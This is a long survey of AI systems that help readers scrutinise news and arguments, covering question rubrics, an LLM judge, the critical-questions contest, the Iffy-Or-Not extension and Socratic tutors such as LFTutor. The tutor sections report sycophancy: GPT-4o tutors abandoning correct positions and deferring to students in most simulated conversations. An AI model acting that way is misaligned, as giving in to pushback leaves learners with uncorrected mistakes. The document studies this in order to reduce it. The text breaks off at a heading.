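Suppose a newspaper article claims that a new tram line has halved car traffic in a town. The table shows how a system might score on a small, invented rubric.

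| Expert's question | Weight | System's closest question | Match | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the tram company paid the author? | 4 | Does the author have financial ties to the tram company? | Very similar | 4 |
| How did the town measure car traffic? | 4 | Are the town's traffic figures reliable? | Similar | 2 |
| Did traffic also fall in nearby towns without trams? | 2 | How much did the tram line cost? | Very different | 0 |
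| Who owns the newspaper? | 1 | Which company owns the newspaper? | Very similar | 1 |

The system earns 7 of 11 points, for a score of 0.64. Missing the question about payments to the author would have lowered its score to 0.27, while missing the question about the newspaper's owner would have lowered it only to 0.55.

Ten teams, including the organisers, submitted 37 sets of questions. The table shows some of the results, all from models available in 2025.

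| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (model undisclosed) | 0.354 |
| GPT-5, simple instructions | 0.307 |
| GPT-5, step-by-step instructions | 0.294 |
| gpt-oss-120b, after searching in rounds | 0.235 |
| ChatGPT 5 Pro Deep Research | 0.231 |
| GPT-4.1, after searching in rounds | 0.226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.218 |
| Lowest score (a version of Mistral Small) | 0.081 |

The best system covered only about a third of the weighted questions. Its lead over the next four systems was not statistically significant, and the organisers couldn't control its settings, so nobody could repeat the test exactly. The 2024 scores measured how good each question looked, while the later scores measured how much of the experts' list the questions covered. The two are therefore not comparable, and the drop from 0.735 to 0.354 doesn't mean that models got worse.

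Searching first didn't guarantee a better score. ChatGPT 5 Pro could search the live web, but it did no better than GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, which searched a collection from before 2022. All three models may have found useful information and then chosen the wrong questions.

Some evidence suggests that the main problem was choosing which questions to ask. When Zhang pooled the best matches from all 37 sets, they covered a large share of the rubric for most articles. No rubric had more than ten questions, so one list of ten could in principle have covered as much. However, the pool contained 370 questions per article, and some probably matched by luck. The third-place team, which scored 0.304, had trained a small model on the 2024 grades to rank its questions. This suggests that models can learn some of what assessors consider important.

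Systems also lost some points because of the scoring rules. The organisers used gpt-oss-120b to filter out questions that covered more than one topic, which removed 11.3% of all submissions. One of these was about who owns and pays for the website Atlas Obscura, and whether that affects what it publishes about where foods come from. Most readers would probably consider that a single sensible line of enquiry, though a newer model could easily split it into two questions.

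All 37 sets came from automatic systems, so there is no human score for comparison. An expert who hadn't seen the rubric would probably also miss many of its questions, given how little the assessors' lists overlapped in 2024. A score of 0.354 therefore shows room for improvement, but not how far the best system is behind a person.

### Reports that answer the questions

The main task in 2025 was to write a report of up to 250 words, with sources, on what a reader should know about each article. Assessors checked the reports against the short answers in the rubrics. Suppose the first question in the tram example had two answers: the company had paid the author, and the author had not disclosed this. A report that gave only one of them would earn two of the four points. Incomplete answers earned half credit, and contradictions counted toward a separate score.

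The organisers' system, running on GPT-4.1, produced the highest-scoring of the 28 sets of reports. It scored 0.230, though the next three sets were not significantly worse. The same system scored significantly lower, at 0.150, with gpt-oss-120b. The two models had written questions about equally well, so GPT-4.1's advantage was probably in choosing or summarising evidence.

A perfect score was not realistic, so these very low scores are not as bad as they look. The average rubric had about 18 short answers, which leaves fewer than 14 words of the report for each. The assessors had also used the live web in 2025, while the systems could cite only pages collected before 2022.

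Still, the best system made some avoidable mistakes. It sometimes used part of its 250 words to report that it had found no information about a publisher. It also stopped searching after one round for 18 of the 30 articles because it rated its evidence as sufficient. A stronger model might detect more of the gaps in the evidence.

Contradictions were rare. The best system's contradiction score was 0.013, and most others were similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factual errors were not the main difficulty. But the contradiction score counts only conflicts with the rubric, so invented facts about things the rubric didn't mention would not affect it.

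Using more trustworthy websites did not solve the problem either. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Nnolim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranked pages partly by the trustworthiness of their websites. The system found more relevant pages from more trustworthy sites, but its questions and reports matched the rubrics only moderately, scoring 0.145 and 0.078 respectively.

### An automatic judge

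Paying experts to score every new system is expensive, and 2025 was the track's last year. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke therefore built an automatic judge, which they describe in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026). They gave gpt-oss-120b the assessors' instructions, the rubrics and some examples that people had labelled. The model then labelled the remaining questions and reports in about 13 hours on one graphics processor.

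Kendall's τ measures how closely the judge's ranking of the systems matches the assessors' ranking. It is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.678 for questions and 0.872 for reports. Ignoring ties, the judge and the assessors agreed on which of two systems was better about 84% of the time for questions and 94% for reports. Some of these comparisons were easy. For example, five of the 26 sets of reports often just repeated the instructions, so any competent judge would have ranked them last.

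The judge was less reliable on individual labels. For reports, it agreed with the assessors 86.7% of the time, but a judge that always chose "not mentioned" would have agreed almost as often, because reports failed to mention 86.4% of the rubric answers. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.50 for reports and 0.47 for questions, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge is therefore good enough to compare systems across many articles, but not to determine whether a particular report covered a particular point.

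To save money, assessors compared each rubric question with only one or two of a system's ten questions. The judge labelled 2,458 of the 66,438 unchecked pairs similar or very similar, so some official scores may be slightly too low.

Anyone can use the judge to test a newer model, and the models of late 2026 would probably do better than those in the table. But the articles and rubrics are public, so a newer model may have been trained on them. A high score would be more convincing on new articles, with rubrics written after the model was trained.

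### Useful questions that experts didn't list

A question can help a reader even if no expert thought of it. In the tram example, a system might ask whether the town had closed any roads during the same period. The answer could undermine the article's main claim, but the question would receive no credit because it isn't in the rubric.

The 2024 results suggest that this happens fairly often. Assessors rated about half of the models' questions excellent or very good, even though the models' lists shared few words with the assessors' lists. Some of the highly rated questions were presumably ones the assessors had not written.

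The rubrics also reflect a particular view of what readers need. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an article in The Verge is headlined "Epic Games is suing Apple", and one of the questions readers "have to know" the answer to is what The Verge is. That answer is essential for someone who has never heard of the site, but many regular readers could skip it. The assessors were trying to anticipate what an average reader would need, and the pilot study showed how much readers' needs vary.

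The rubrics are still useful despite this objection because they are designed to catch omissions that direct grading can miss. For example, assessors grading questions directly can reward a list that asks about every expert in an article but not about the misleading statistic at its centre. The best test would give credit for covering the rubric and have assessors grade the questions that don't match it.

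Neither method measures whether readers judge articles better. An expert may be right that a fact matters, but readers may ignore it, misunderstand it or already know it. Zhang acknowledges this and proposes a trial in which some people see only the article, some also see questions, and others get a report. The trial would record their judgments, confidence and which sources they consulted. Everyone would later judge new articles without help, which would show whether they had learned to ask such questions themselves.

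## Questions about weaknesses in an argument

An honest author with reliable sources can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Critical questions target this problem, and a reader can often start answering them without leaving the page.

### Argumentation schemes

Most everyday arguments make their conclusions likely, not certain. If a forecaster predicts rain, it is sensible to take an umbrella, though the forecaster may be wrong. The philosopher Douglas Walton studied the common patterns in such arguments, called argumentation schemes. In 2008, Walton, Reed and Macagno published a catalogue of schemes, each with critical questions about where arguments of that type tend to fail.

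One of the most familiar schemes is the appeal to expert opinion:

1. A person is an expert in some subject.
2. The person says that a claim within that subject is true.
3. Therefore, the claim is probably true.

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who argues that you don't need sunscreen today because Dr. Smith says it isn't necessary in May. The questions below are adapted from the paper's, and the answers are made up.

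| Possible weakness | Critical question | An answer that would weaken the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Is Dr. Smith an expert in skin care? | Dr. Smith is an economist. |
| Trustworthiness | Might Dr. Smith be biased? | Dr. Smith owns a tanning salon. |
| Misquotation | What exactly did Dr. Smith say? | The advice was for northern Norway. |
| Other experts | Do other experts in skin care agree? | Most of them recommend sunscreen in May. |
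| Evidence | Does the claim fit the evidence about the sun in May? | People often get sunburned in May. |

If all the answers are good, it is reasonable to believe Dr. Smith. If Dr. Smith turns out to be an economist, the argument gives you no reason to skip sunscreen, but it doesn't show that you need any.

The same scheme can therefore produce a good argument or a fallacy, a common flaw in reasoning that leaves a conclusion unsupported but not necessarily false. For example, citing a dermatologist about sunscreen is sensible, but citing an economist about it is the fallacy usually called an appeal to authority.

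*COGNAC at CQs-Gen 2025* (Islam, Erana and Finlayson, 2025) summarises the questions to ask about many other schemes. For an analogy, the reader should ask whether the differences between the two cases matter, and for a causal claim, whether something else could explain the effect. A reader of Milloy's argument that forests have always burned might ask whether a warmer climate could make forest fires worse.

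### The 2025 shared task

In *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), Calvo Figueras and Agerri proposed that language models could write questions about weaknesses in an argument. According to Islam and colleagues, only 27% of the models' questions in that study were valid. Many of the others were too general, introduced ideas that weren't in the text, or only tested reading comprehension.

The next year, the two researchers and five colleagues organised a shared task, in which teams build systems for the same problem and compare their scores. Each system had to write three critical questions about each short passage of argument. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries from 13 teams.

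The data consisted of 220 passages, averaging 738 characters. They came from the 2016 US presidential debates, Reddit discussions of those debates, the BBC radio programme Moral Maze, and online comments about airline rules. The organisers collected about 5,000 questions on these passages, some based on Walton's templates and some written by Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model. Journalists and fact-checkers then labelled each question.

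The examples in the table concern a Moral Maze speaker who said that one form of capitalism had not generated enough surplus, so money had not flowed into industry.

| Label | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge one of the arguments | Could anything else explain why the money didn't go into industry? |
| Unhelpful | The question is valid but unlikely to challenge an argument | What does the speaker mean by "the developed world"? |
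| Invalid | The question can't challenge any of the arguments | Does the argument support socialist policies? |

People often disagreed about these labels. In the last practice round, Cohen's κ between two annotators was 0.54. One person could easily label a question about "the developed world" unhelpful when another would label it useful.

The organisers kept 34 passages for the final test, so each team's score depended on 102 questions. A program compared each new question with the labelled ones, using the same cosine measure that ReadProbe uses to select web pages. If the closest labelled question scored at least 0.65, the program gave the new question the same label. The organisers labelled the rest by hand for each team's best entry. A team's score was the share of its questions that were useful.

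| Team | Models | Useful questions (of 102) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | GPT-4o | 69 | 67.6% |
| COGNAC | GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 62.7% |
| StateCloud | Qwen2.5-72B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | 61 | 59.8% |
| DayDreamer | GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 58.8% |
| Webis | Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4 14B | 58 | 56.9% |
| Organisers' better baseline | Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 52.9% |
| Organisers' other baseline | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 45 | 44.1% |

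The winner's lead of five questions could easily be due to chance. The choice of model usually mattered more than the wording of the instructions, but bigger models weren't always better. The better of the two baselines used a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other used one with 72 billion.

The organisers also made the test deliberately hard. They chose passages with a more even mix of labels, so only 43% of the existing questions about them were useful, compared with 67% in the practice data. COGNAC's score fell from 83% in practice to 63% in the test. The team suspected that its method, which gave the model examples of labelled questions about similar passages, worked less well on unfamiliar arguments.

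Labelling questions by hand changed the winner. The program counted 51 useful questions from ELLIS Alicante and 63 from COGNAC. The organisers then found 18 more useful ones among the 28 or 29 ELLIS Alicante questions that the program couldn't match to its list of expected questions. Like the experts' rubrics for news articles, a fixed list can miss good questions that its writers hadn't thought of.

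### One model proposes and another selects

Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025), in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, describe the winning design. It uses a "Questioner" and a "Judge":

1. The Questioner writes four questions about the passage.
2. It writes four more with the help of definitions and question templates for the schemes that the passage uses.
3. The Judge reads all eight and selects the three most useful.

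If several questions are nearly the same, the Judge is instructed to treat the repetition as a sign of importance and keep the most relevant version.

Favero and colleagues used the schemes for only half of the questions because using them for every question reduced variety. In an experiment with two small 2024 models, the share of selected questions that were useful was 58% without schemes, 57% with schemes and 62% with a mixture. The mixture also gave the Judge twice as many questions to choose from, but other tests suggest that this wasn't why it scored higher. In *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025*, Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues (2025) similarly found that prompts built on Walton's schemes produced rigid questions and didn't improve their score.

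Favero and colleagues compared the Judge with random selection of three of the eight questions and with an ideal selector that had access to the labels. The Questioner was Llama 3.1 8B and the Judge was Gemma 2 9B.

| How the three questions were selected | Share that were useful |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.9% |
| By the Judge | 59.3% |
| By the ideal selector | 93.5% |

The Questioner nearly always wrote three useful questions, but the Judge was only slightly better than chance at finding them. Choosing the right questions also seemed to be the main problem for news articles.

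Calvo Figueras and Agerri found a similar weakness in other models. When they asked LLMs, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, their agreement with human annotators never exceeded 0.1 on Cohen's κ. A stronger model would probably select better questions but is unlikely to match the ideal selector, which also benefits from labels another annotator might have disputed.

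Favero and colleagues emphasise small, free models that can run on a student's laptop, but the winning entry used GPT-4o for both roles. The program counted 50% of the winning entry's questions as useful, compared with 36% for the version with only small models. The organisers hand-labelled only the best entry from each team, so the small version's true score was probably higher, but no one knows by how much.

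### What the scores leave out

Some of the worst questions came from misunderstanding the passage. In one passage, Hillary Clinton explained her opposition to an agreement without naming it, and many systems invented an agreement to ask about. In another, the debate moderator Lester Holt challenged Donald Trump. The systems were supposed to question Holt's argument, but many wrote questions for Trump that supported it. Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes.

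A system can also score well by asking nearly the same question every time. Of the 11 models that Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested separately, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, at 57%, but its questions were among the least varied. It often asked what evidence supported a particular claim. The question is sensible, but a reader who saw it under every paragraph would probably start to ignore it.

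A question counts as "useful" if an answer to it could weaken the argument, so people can ask useful questions about excellent arguments too. The systems had to write three questions for every passage, however sound it was. On a news site, this could make readers more sceptical of everything, as with tool A in the earlier example. Calvo Figueras and Agerri left it to future work to test whether critical questions improve people's thinking.

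### Explanations reworded as questions

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 participants judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the reasons given. The study compared giving people no help, an AI's explanation of its judgment, or similar information phrased as a question.

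Suppose a reader sees the claim that cities with more police have more crime, so police cause crime. An AI could explain that the conclusion doesn't follow, because two things can occur together without one causing the other. Or it could ask, "If cities with more police have more crime, does it follow that police cause crime?" The question draws attention to the same inference but leaves the reader to find the flaw.

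People given AI-written questions were significantly better at recognising logically flawed statements than people given explanations or no help. This is striking because the AI was always right, so people given explanations could have done very well by accepting them.

But people who became suspicious of every statement would also catch more flawed ones, so interpreting the result also requires knowing their accuracy on valid statements. Because the AI was always correct, the study also couldn't test what happens when a question points to a flaw that isn't there.

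Logical validity is also different from truth. Suppose someone argues that lightning starts every wildfire in Canada, and therefore started the one near Fort McMurray. The conclusion follows from the premise, but the premise is false because people start many wildfires. A person could become very good at judging validity and still accept the false premise.

There seems to be no direct replication of the study. The closest challenge is a later experiment by Sabouri and colleagues, in which plain evidence made people more accurate about factual claims but Socratic questions did not. The two results are compatible because a statement contains everything people need to judge whether its conclusion follows, but judging a factual claim may require a fact that the question doesn't supply. Critical questions may therefore work best on flaws visible in the text.

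MIT Media Lab's project page *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* appears to describe the same experiment and lists 210 participants. It also reports that questions increased people's desire to check other sources. A study of a browser extension offers some evidence on whether people act on that desire.

### Iffy-Or-Not

Lim and colleagues began designing the extension, Iffy-Or-Not, by having 12 students read Reddit discussions before and after a short lesson on argument and persuasion. Many said the lesson made them more critical, but they also found reading this way tiring. The designers concluded that software should find the suspicious passages so that readers could save their effort for checking them.

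When a reader clicks "Find Iffy Content", the extension scans the page and offers three kinds of help:

- **Highlights.** It colours passages that seem to contain a fallacy. Readers can hover over a passage for an explanation, or mark other passages themselves.
- **Searches.** For each highlighted passage, it suggests three search queries, each with a summary of three findings from the web. Readers can also enter their own search terms or open a Google search.
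- **Questions.** Under the heading "Food for Thought", it shows critical questions about the passage, which readers can replace with new ones. They can also discuss the passage with other users.

The searches, much like ReadProbe, help with facts that a critical question can't supply, but Iffy-Or-Not starts from a suspected flaw in the reasoning.

It looks for five fallacies. The examples below are made up, and the last column shows how often the model failed to identify each fallacy in a test.

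| Fallacy | The flaw | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the person | Attacks the speaker instead of the argument | The author has ties to oil companies, so his figures are wrong. | 9% |
| Appeal to authority | Relies on someone who isn't an expert on the subject | A famous actor says the fires are natural. | 23% |
| Appeal to popularity | Treats a common belief as proof | Everyone knows that fires are getting rarer. | 27% |
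| Appeal to emotion | Uses feelings in place of a reason | If you cared about firefighters, you would agree with me. | 24% |
| Questionable cause | Assumes that one thing caused another because they occur together | Fires fell after the election, so the new government prevented them. | 13% |

The first example shows how easily a good investigative question, about an author's financial ties, can lead to a bad argument.

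Lim and colleagues also planned to include hasty generalisations and red herrings (irrelevant distractions), but dropped them because the model was too poor at detecting them. They acknowledge that readers can often spot personal attacks and emotional appeals themselves, and that a tool would be more helpful with subtler flaws.

### How accurate the highlights were

The extension ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The researchers tested it on 531 examples of fallacies, mostly from quiz websites for students, and 99 scientific facts. It classified 85% of them correctly. Among the items in which the model found a fallacy, it was correct 84% of the time, and this is the figure the researchers gave users.

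Most errors involved choosing the wrong fallacy. The model missed only 16 of the 531 fallacies completely, and it wrongly found fallacies in about four of the 99 facts. But quiz examples are usually clearer than Reddit comments, and it is much easier to tell a bad argument from a scientific fact than from a good argument on the same subject.

The 84% figure is also a poor guide to how many highlights would be right on an ordinary page. Suppose 10 of a page's 100 sentences contain a fallacy. If the model catches eight of them but also flags one in ten of the others, it will highlight 17 sentences, and nine of those highlights will be wrong. A better model could flag far fewer sound sentences, so this problem may have shrunk considerably since the study.

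### What people did with it

Eighteen people, most of them with university degrees, tried the extension. Each worked on one Reddit post with it and another without it, spending up to 15 minutes per post. The posts were about population decline, weight loss, children's internet access, and AI taking jobs. Participants chose the two most dubious passages and wrote a message about each to inform later readers. They could search the web both times.

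| Average per person | Without Iffy-Or-Not | With Iffy-Or-Not | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches started | 2.89 | 4.06 | 0.007 |
| Search results viewed | 4.39 | 6.32 | 0.047 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 64.7 | 60.2 | 0.244 |

People searched significantly more with the extension and didn't find the task significantly harder. But they were instructed to use its features, so the increase doesn't show how much they would search outside the study.

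The increase in results viewed is also less impressive than it looks, because it includes the extension's summaries and the short answers on Google's results page. Without the extension, people opened an average of 2.61 links from their browser searches. With it, they opened 1.11, plus 0.50 of the sources cited in its summaries. So they may have seen more search results but read fewer web pages. This could be efficient if the summaries are good, but it isn't clearly more lateral reading.

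People usually structured their messages the same way with and without the extension, for example by giving an opinion and then a link. They also included similar amounts of detail and were about equally satisfied with what they wrote. The researchers didn't score whether the messages were correct, so the study can't show whether the extra searching led to better conclusions.

Another limitation was that the task required everyone to find something dubious, so the study couldn't show whether the extension helped people recognise a sound argument. Lim and colleagues report that the extension made people more attentive and more cynical, but cynicism is useful only if it is directed mainly at bad arguments.

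In interviews, 13 people said the task was easier with the extension. They liked having searches beside the text and said the questions showed them new angles. A question about whether the author's tone was respectful led one participant to object in a message that the passage was disrespectful and a stereotype. This shows that a question can change what someone writes, but not that it improves their judgment, since a disrespectful author may still be right.

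Others found the questions too general, and one suggested answering them with summaries from the web. Students who used CoNewsReader had wanted the same thing.

The less people enjoyed hard thinking, the more they used the extension (a correlation of −0.59). This is encouraging, since cognitive forcing had mainly helped those who enjoyed thinking. But they may not have benefited more from the extension, and this was one of nine correlations measured in only 18 people. Participants who rated their own media literacy higher found the extension more useful.

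### Fallacious arguments with true conclusions

Suppose a commenter claims that Canada's wildfires burn more land than they used to, and the reason they give is that everyone says so. This is an appeal to popularity, and Iffy-Or-Not could reasonably highlight it. But fire records support the conclusion. A reader who decides the conclusion is false because the argument for it is bad commits the fallacy fallacy.

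Most participants said they had avoided dismissing a claim as false just because an argument for it was flawed, but three thought they had made this mistake. One said that "it's easy to dismiss something as false if it contains a fallacy". The true number could be higher, because people may not notice when they do this. A better test would be to show people bad arguments for true claims and measure whether the highlights reduced belief in those claims.

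The designers' main protection against this problem was to explain that a fallacy means only that someone has failed to prove a point, and they propose no further remedy. The tool could pair each highlight with a short summary of the evidence for the conclusion itself. In this example, the reader would learn that the argument is bad but that the area burned has grown.

### Text that the tool doesn't flag

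One participant worried that people would assume everything outside the highlights was accurate. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. When a tool labels some content as doubtful, unlabelled content can seem more credible than it should. The original research was about warnings on false content, but readers might make the same inference from highlights about reasoning.

This is a serious risk for a tool that looks for only five fallacies. Milloy's claim about declining wildfires misleads by leaving out the area burned. That omission isn't a personal attack, an appeal to emotion or any other flaw on the list, so the extension could work perfectly and still leave the claim unmarked. A better model could cover more kinds of flaw, but readers might then trust whatever it missed even more.

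Lim and colleagues suggest putting a small summary of the fallacies at the end of the text and showing the highlights only when a reader opens the summary, so that people read the whole text before seeing what the tool found. The researchers point out that this could also backfire, because people often resist correction once they have formed a belief. They haven't tested which problem is worse.

The same participant worried that people would stop thinking and rely on the highlights. To reduce this risk, the researchers propose a short delay before the highlights appear, though people tend to dislike waiting. They also suggest letting users challenge a highlight and replacing it if enough users agree. This could correct obvious errors, but the majority on a political forum might also vote to remove highlights from arguments it likes.

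Only one person said that being told the model was 84% accurate made them trust the tool more, and 13 expressed some scepticism. The researchers take this as a sign that overreliance may be less of a problem, but people can say they distrust a tool and still follow it.

### Readers who want answers

One participant disliked the extension because it kept giving "more and more questions" when they wanted a simple answer. They compared the task to writing an argumentative essay. Another objected to a tool criticising opinions on a forum, where people should be free to say what they like. A third read online forums to see extreme opinions and didn't want help evaluating them.

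These objections are partly about motivation, so a better model wouldn't necessarily resolve them. Someone reading an argument about films for fun may have no reason to examine its logic. When asked about a public release, seven of the 18 participants supported it, three said they wouldn't use the tool, and eight said it would depend on the context. Several would rather use it for news, research papers or university discussions.

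Lim and colleagues accept that other tools may suit some of these readers better. They propose switches to turn each feature on or off for people who find the extension overwhelming. They would also remove the discussion area, since most forums already have one. Finally, they would put the critical questions in the same panel as the searches to bring each question closer to an answer, as several participants had wanted.

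## Tutors that hold a Socratic dialogue

A Socratic tutor can adapt its questions to a reader's replies, which a fixed list of questions can't do. Suppose a reader of the wildfire article says that climate change isn't making Canada's fires worse, because there are fewer of them. The tutor could ask why fewer fires would prove that. If the reader replies that fewer fires must mean less damage, the tutor can ask what happens when each fire burns more land. If the reader instead replies that arsonists started most of the fires anyway, the tutor needs a different question.

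A dialogue also requires more of the software, which has to detect when a reader dodges a question, changes the subject or confidently defends a bad argument.

### Why ordinary chatbots do this badly

An ordinary chatbot will ask Socratic questions when told to, but its training makes it hard to keep this up. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's preferences between replies, which can reward a smooth conversation more than an accurate one. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that this conflicts with good teaching, because a tutor often has to bring up a student's mistake and work through it. They use "sycophancy" to mean giving in to a student who pushes back.

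A Socratic tutor also needs a plan that lasts for many turns. It has to keep track of the point in dispute and pursue one weakness at a time, while an ordinary chatbot tends to follow the latest message.

### An early tutor without human students

In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (2024), Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried to solve this with extra training, a year before their team won the critical-questions contest. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 600 examples of questions people had asked in reply to opinions on Reddit's Change My View forum. Crowdworkers had sorted the questions by Socratic type, so the models learned to ask a particular type of question about a particular statement. The researchers then instructed the tutor to act as a strict Socratic philosopher and ask one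 short question at a time, using only what was already in the conversation. Both versions were small enough to run on a laptop, which keeps a student's conversations private.

The topics came from Theory of Knowledge, an International Baccalaureate course, and included whether replicability is necessary in the production of knowledge. Favero and colleagues compared the Socratic tutor with a basic tutor, told to answer the student "but do not help him", and a random tutor, told to write meaningless text.

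Each tutor held 100 five-turn conversations with a student played by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and no human students took part. The same model rated the critical thinking in the student's answers. The other scores measured how closely those answers matched a summary of what a good answer should contain.

| Tutor | Critical thinking (0–1) | Overlap in wording (0–1) | Similarity in meaning (0–1) |
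|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic, 13 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Socratic, 7 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Basic | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Random | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

The Socratic tutors scored significantly higher than the other two, and the difference between the two sizes was not significant. Favero and colleagues concluded that students who talked to the Socratic tutor had improved their critical thinking, but the experiment can't show this because the simulated student had no memory of the conversation and could only react to the tutor's latest message. The researchers had removed its memory after finding that this made the dialogues more coherent. Scores rose from turn to turn, but each score covered all the student's answers up to that point, so later scores were based on more text.

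The Socratic tutor could also beat the basic tutor very easily, because the basic tutor had been told not to help. It did better than an untrained Llama 2 in an extra comparison, but the researchers simply sent that model the same request for help five times.

The scores also have problems. The summary for the replicability question argues that replicability is crucial, so a student who pointed out that historians study events nobody can repeat would probably have matched it less well. The student paired with the random tutor still scored 0.31 for critical thinking. Favero and colleagues planned to test the tutor with real students next.

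### How GPT-4o failed as a tutor

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a more elaborate tutor called LFTutor. They first studied what goes wrong when an ordinary model tutors. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played both teacher and student in 100 conversations about passages from US presidential debates. The teacher had to convince the student that a passage was logically flawed, and the student had to defend it for up to ten rounds. Three people then looked for faults in the teaching.

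| Fault | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Failed to ask the student for evidence | 94% |
| Relied on one general strategy | 90% |
| Gave up its position | 85% |
| Followed the student's lead | 82% |
| Repeated points without adding anything | 60% |
| Never explicitly challenged the student | 53% |
| Named fallacies without explaining them | 43% |
| Drifted off the subject | 35% |
| Misidentified the fallacy | 12% |

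The teacher's one general strategy was to recommend "broader context" or "balanced perspectives" without explaining what was wrong with the passage. This advice fits any passage, so it gives a student nothing specific to think about. Some faults also led to others. Once the teacher had agreed with the student, it had little left to challenge and often repeated the student's praise for the passage.

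These faults were partly due to the instructions, which hadn't told GPT-4o to ask for evidence. When the researchers later gave it a list of faults to avoid, it asked for evidence in 96% of conversations, but it still gave up its position in about half of them.

### Claim, grounds and warrant

LFTutor uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to look for weaknesses. The model divides an argument into a claim, the grounds (evidence) for it, and a warrant, the assumption that connects the grounds to the claim. The first example below comes from Shi and colleagues, and the second is made up.

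| Part | A political candidate | Wildfires |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The candidate is unsuitable. | Climate change isn't making Canada's fires worse. |
| Grounds | The candidate's friend was involved in scandals. | Canada has fewer fires than it used to. |
| Warrant | A friend's scandals show that a candidate is incompetent. | If fires were getting worse, there would be more of them. |

In both examples, the grounds may be true, but the warrant is weak. People often leave the warrant unstated, so a reader who checks only the stated facts can miss the problem. The three parts apply to almost any argument, so the tutor doesn't first have to work out whether the argument is an analogy, an appeal to an expert or some other scheme.

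### LFTutor's four steps

Suppose LFTutor were discussing the wildfire argument, and the reader replied that government records show a steady fall in the number of fires. It would respond in four steps:

1. **Disagreement check.** LFTutor keeps a list of the points on which it and the reader have disagreed. An LLM checks whether the reply is relevant and whether the reader has made the point before. This one is new, so LFTutor adds it to the list. If the reader had repeated an old claim with the same example, LFTutor would have skipped the next two steps and asked for a new example or assumption.
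2. **Intent detection.** The LLM answers four yes-or-no questions. Is the reader asking for an explanation? Does the reader's argument lack evidence? Does it need another assumption? Does it contain a clear flaw? Here the reader has given evidence but hasn't explained why the number of fires is the right measure, so the answer to the last two questions is probably yes.
3. **Choice of strategy.** LFTutor can explain, ask for evidence, question an assumption or refute the argument. If several would fit, it chooses whichever comes first in that order. In this case it questions the assumption.
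4. **Verified reply.** The LLM writes a reply of at most 60 words, without naming any fallacies. It might write that the argument works only if the number of fires shows how bad they are, and ask why the reader assumes this. Another check confirms that the reply follows the strategy and is relevant. If it fails, the LLM rewrites it.

The reader might then reply that every fire does about the same damage. The argument would now have all three parts, and LFTutor could refute it by pointing out that the largest fires burn far more land than the rest. LFTutor doesn't search the web, so the underlying model would have to supply that fact from its training.

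Refutation comes last so that readers state their evidence and assumptions before LFTutor attacks the argument as a whole. In a small test with the order reversed, LFTutor led the discussion in 23% of conversations, down from 44%.

### Results with simulated students

Shi and colleagues compared LFTutor with plain GPT-4o and with GPT-4o given the list of faults to avoid. GPT-4o also powered LFTutor and simulated the students. Each tutor held 1,000 conversations, and QwQ-32B, a 2025 model, judged them. The table shows how often each tutor did what it was supposed to do. It omits two figures for plain GPT-4o that conflict with the researchers' breakdown by type of fallacy.

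| | Plain GPT-4o | GPT-4o with list of faults | LFTutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the subject | 69% | 74% | 85% |
| Kept its position | 9% | 48% | 88% |
| Avoided empty repetition | – | 43% | 78% |
| Challenged the student | – | 100% | 100% |
| Asked for evidence | 11% | 96% | 96% |
| Avoided vague, general advice | 43% | 63% | 91% |
| Explained or avoided fallacy names | 49% | 28% | 95% |
| Led the discussion | 4% | 42% | 44% |

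The list of faults was enough to make GPT-4o challenge students and ask for evidence. The four steps helped it most with keeping its position and naming fallacies, but barely helped it lead the discussion.

The researchers also tested versions of LFTutor with parts removed, each on 100 passages. Without the final check, the tutor asked for evidence in only 55% of conversations. When it could use several strategies in one reply, it kept its position in only 61%.

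Some simulated students had instructions to provoke a particular fault, for example by being very persuasive or constantly changing the subject. On average, LFTutor avoided the targeted fault 61% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-4o with the list of faults. LFTutor kept its position against 84% of the persuasive students but stayed on the subject with only 38% of the distracting ones.

When the researchers inspected the judge's labels, 80% to 92% were correct, depending on the fault. That is accurate enough to trust a difference as large as 9% versus 88%, but not one as small as 42% versus 44%.

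A better model needs much less of this help. Plain Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, averaged 80% across the eight measures, compared with about 31% for plain GPT-4o. Adding LFTutor's four steps raised Gemini's average to 88%, but the share of its conversations without empty repetition fell from 98% to 62%. Models from late 2026 may gain even less.

### Results with people

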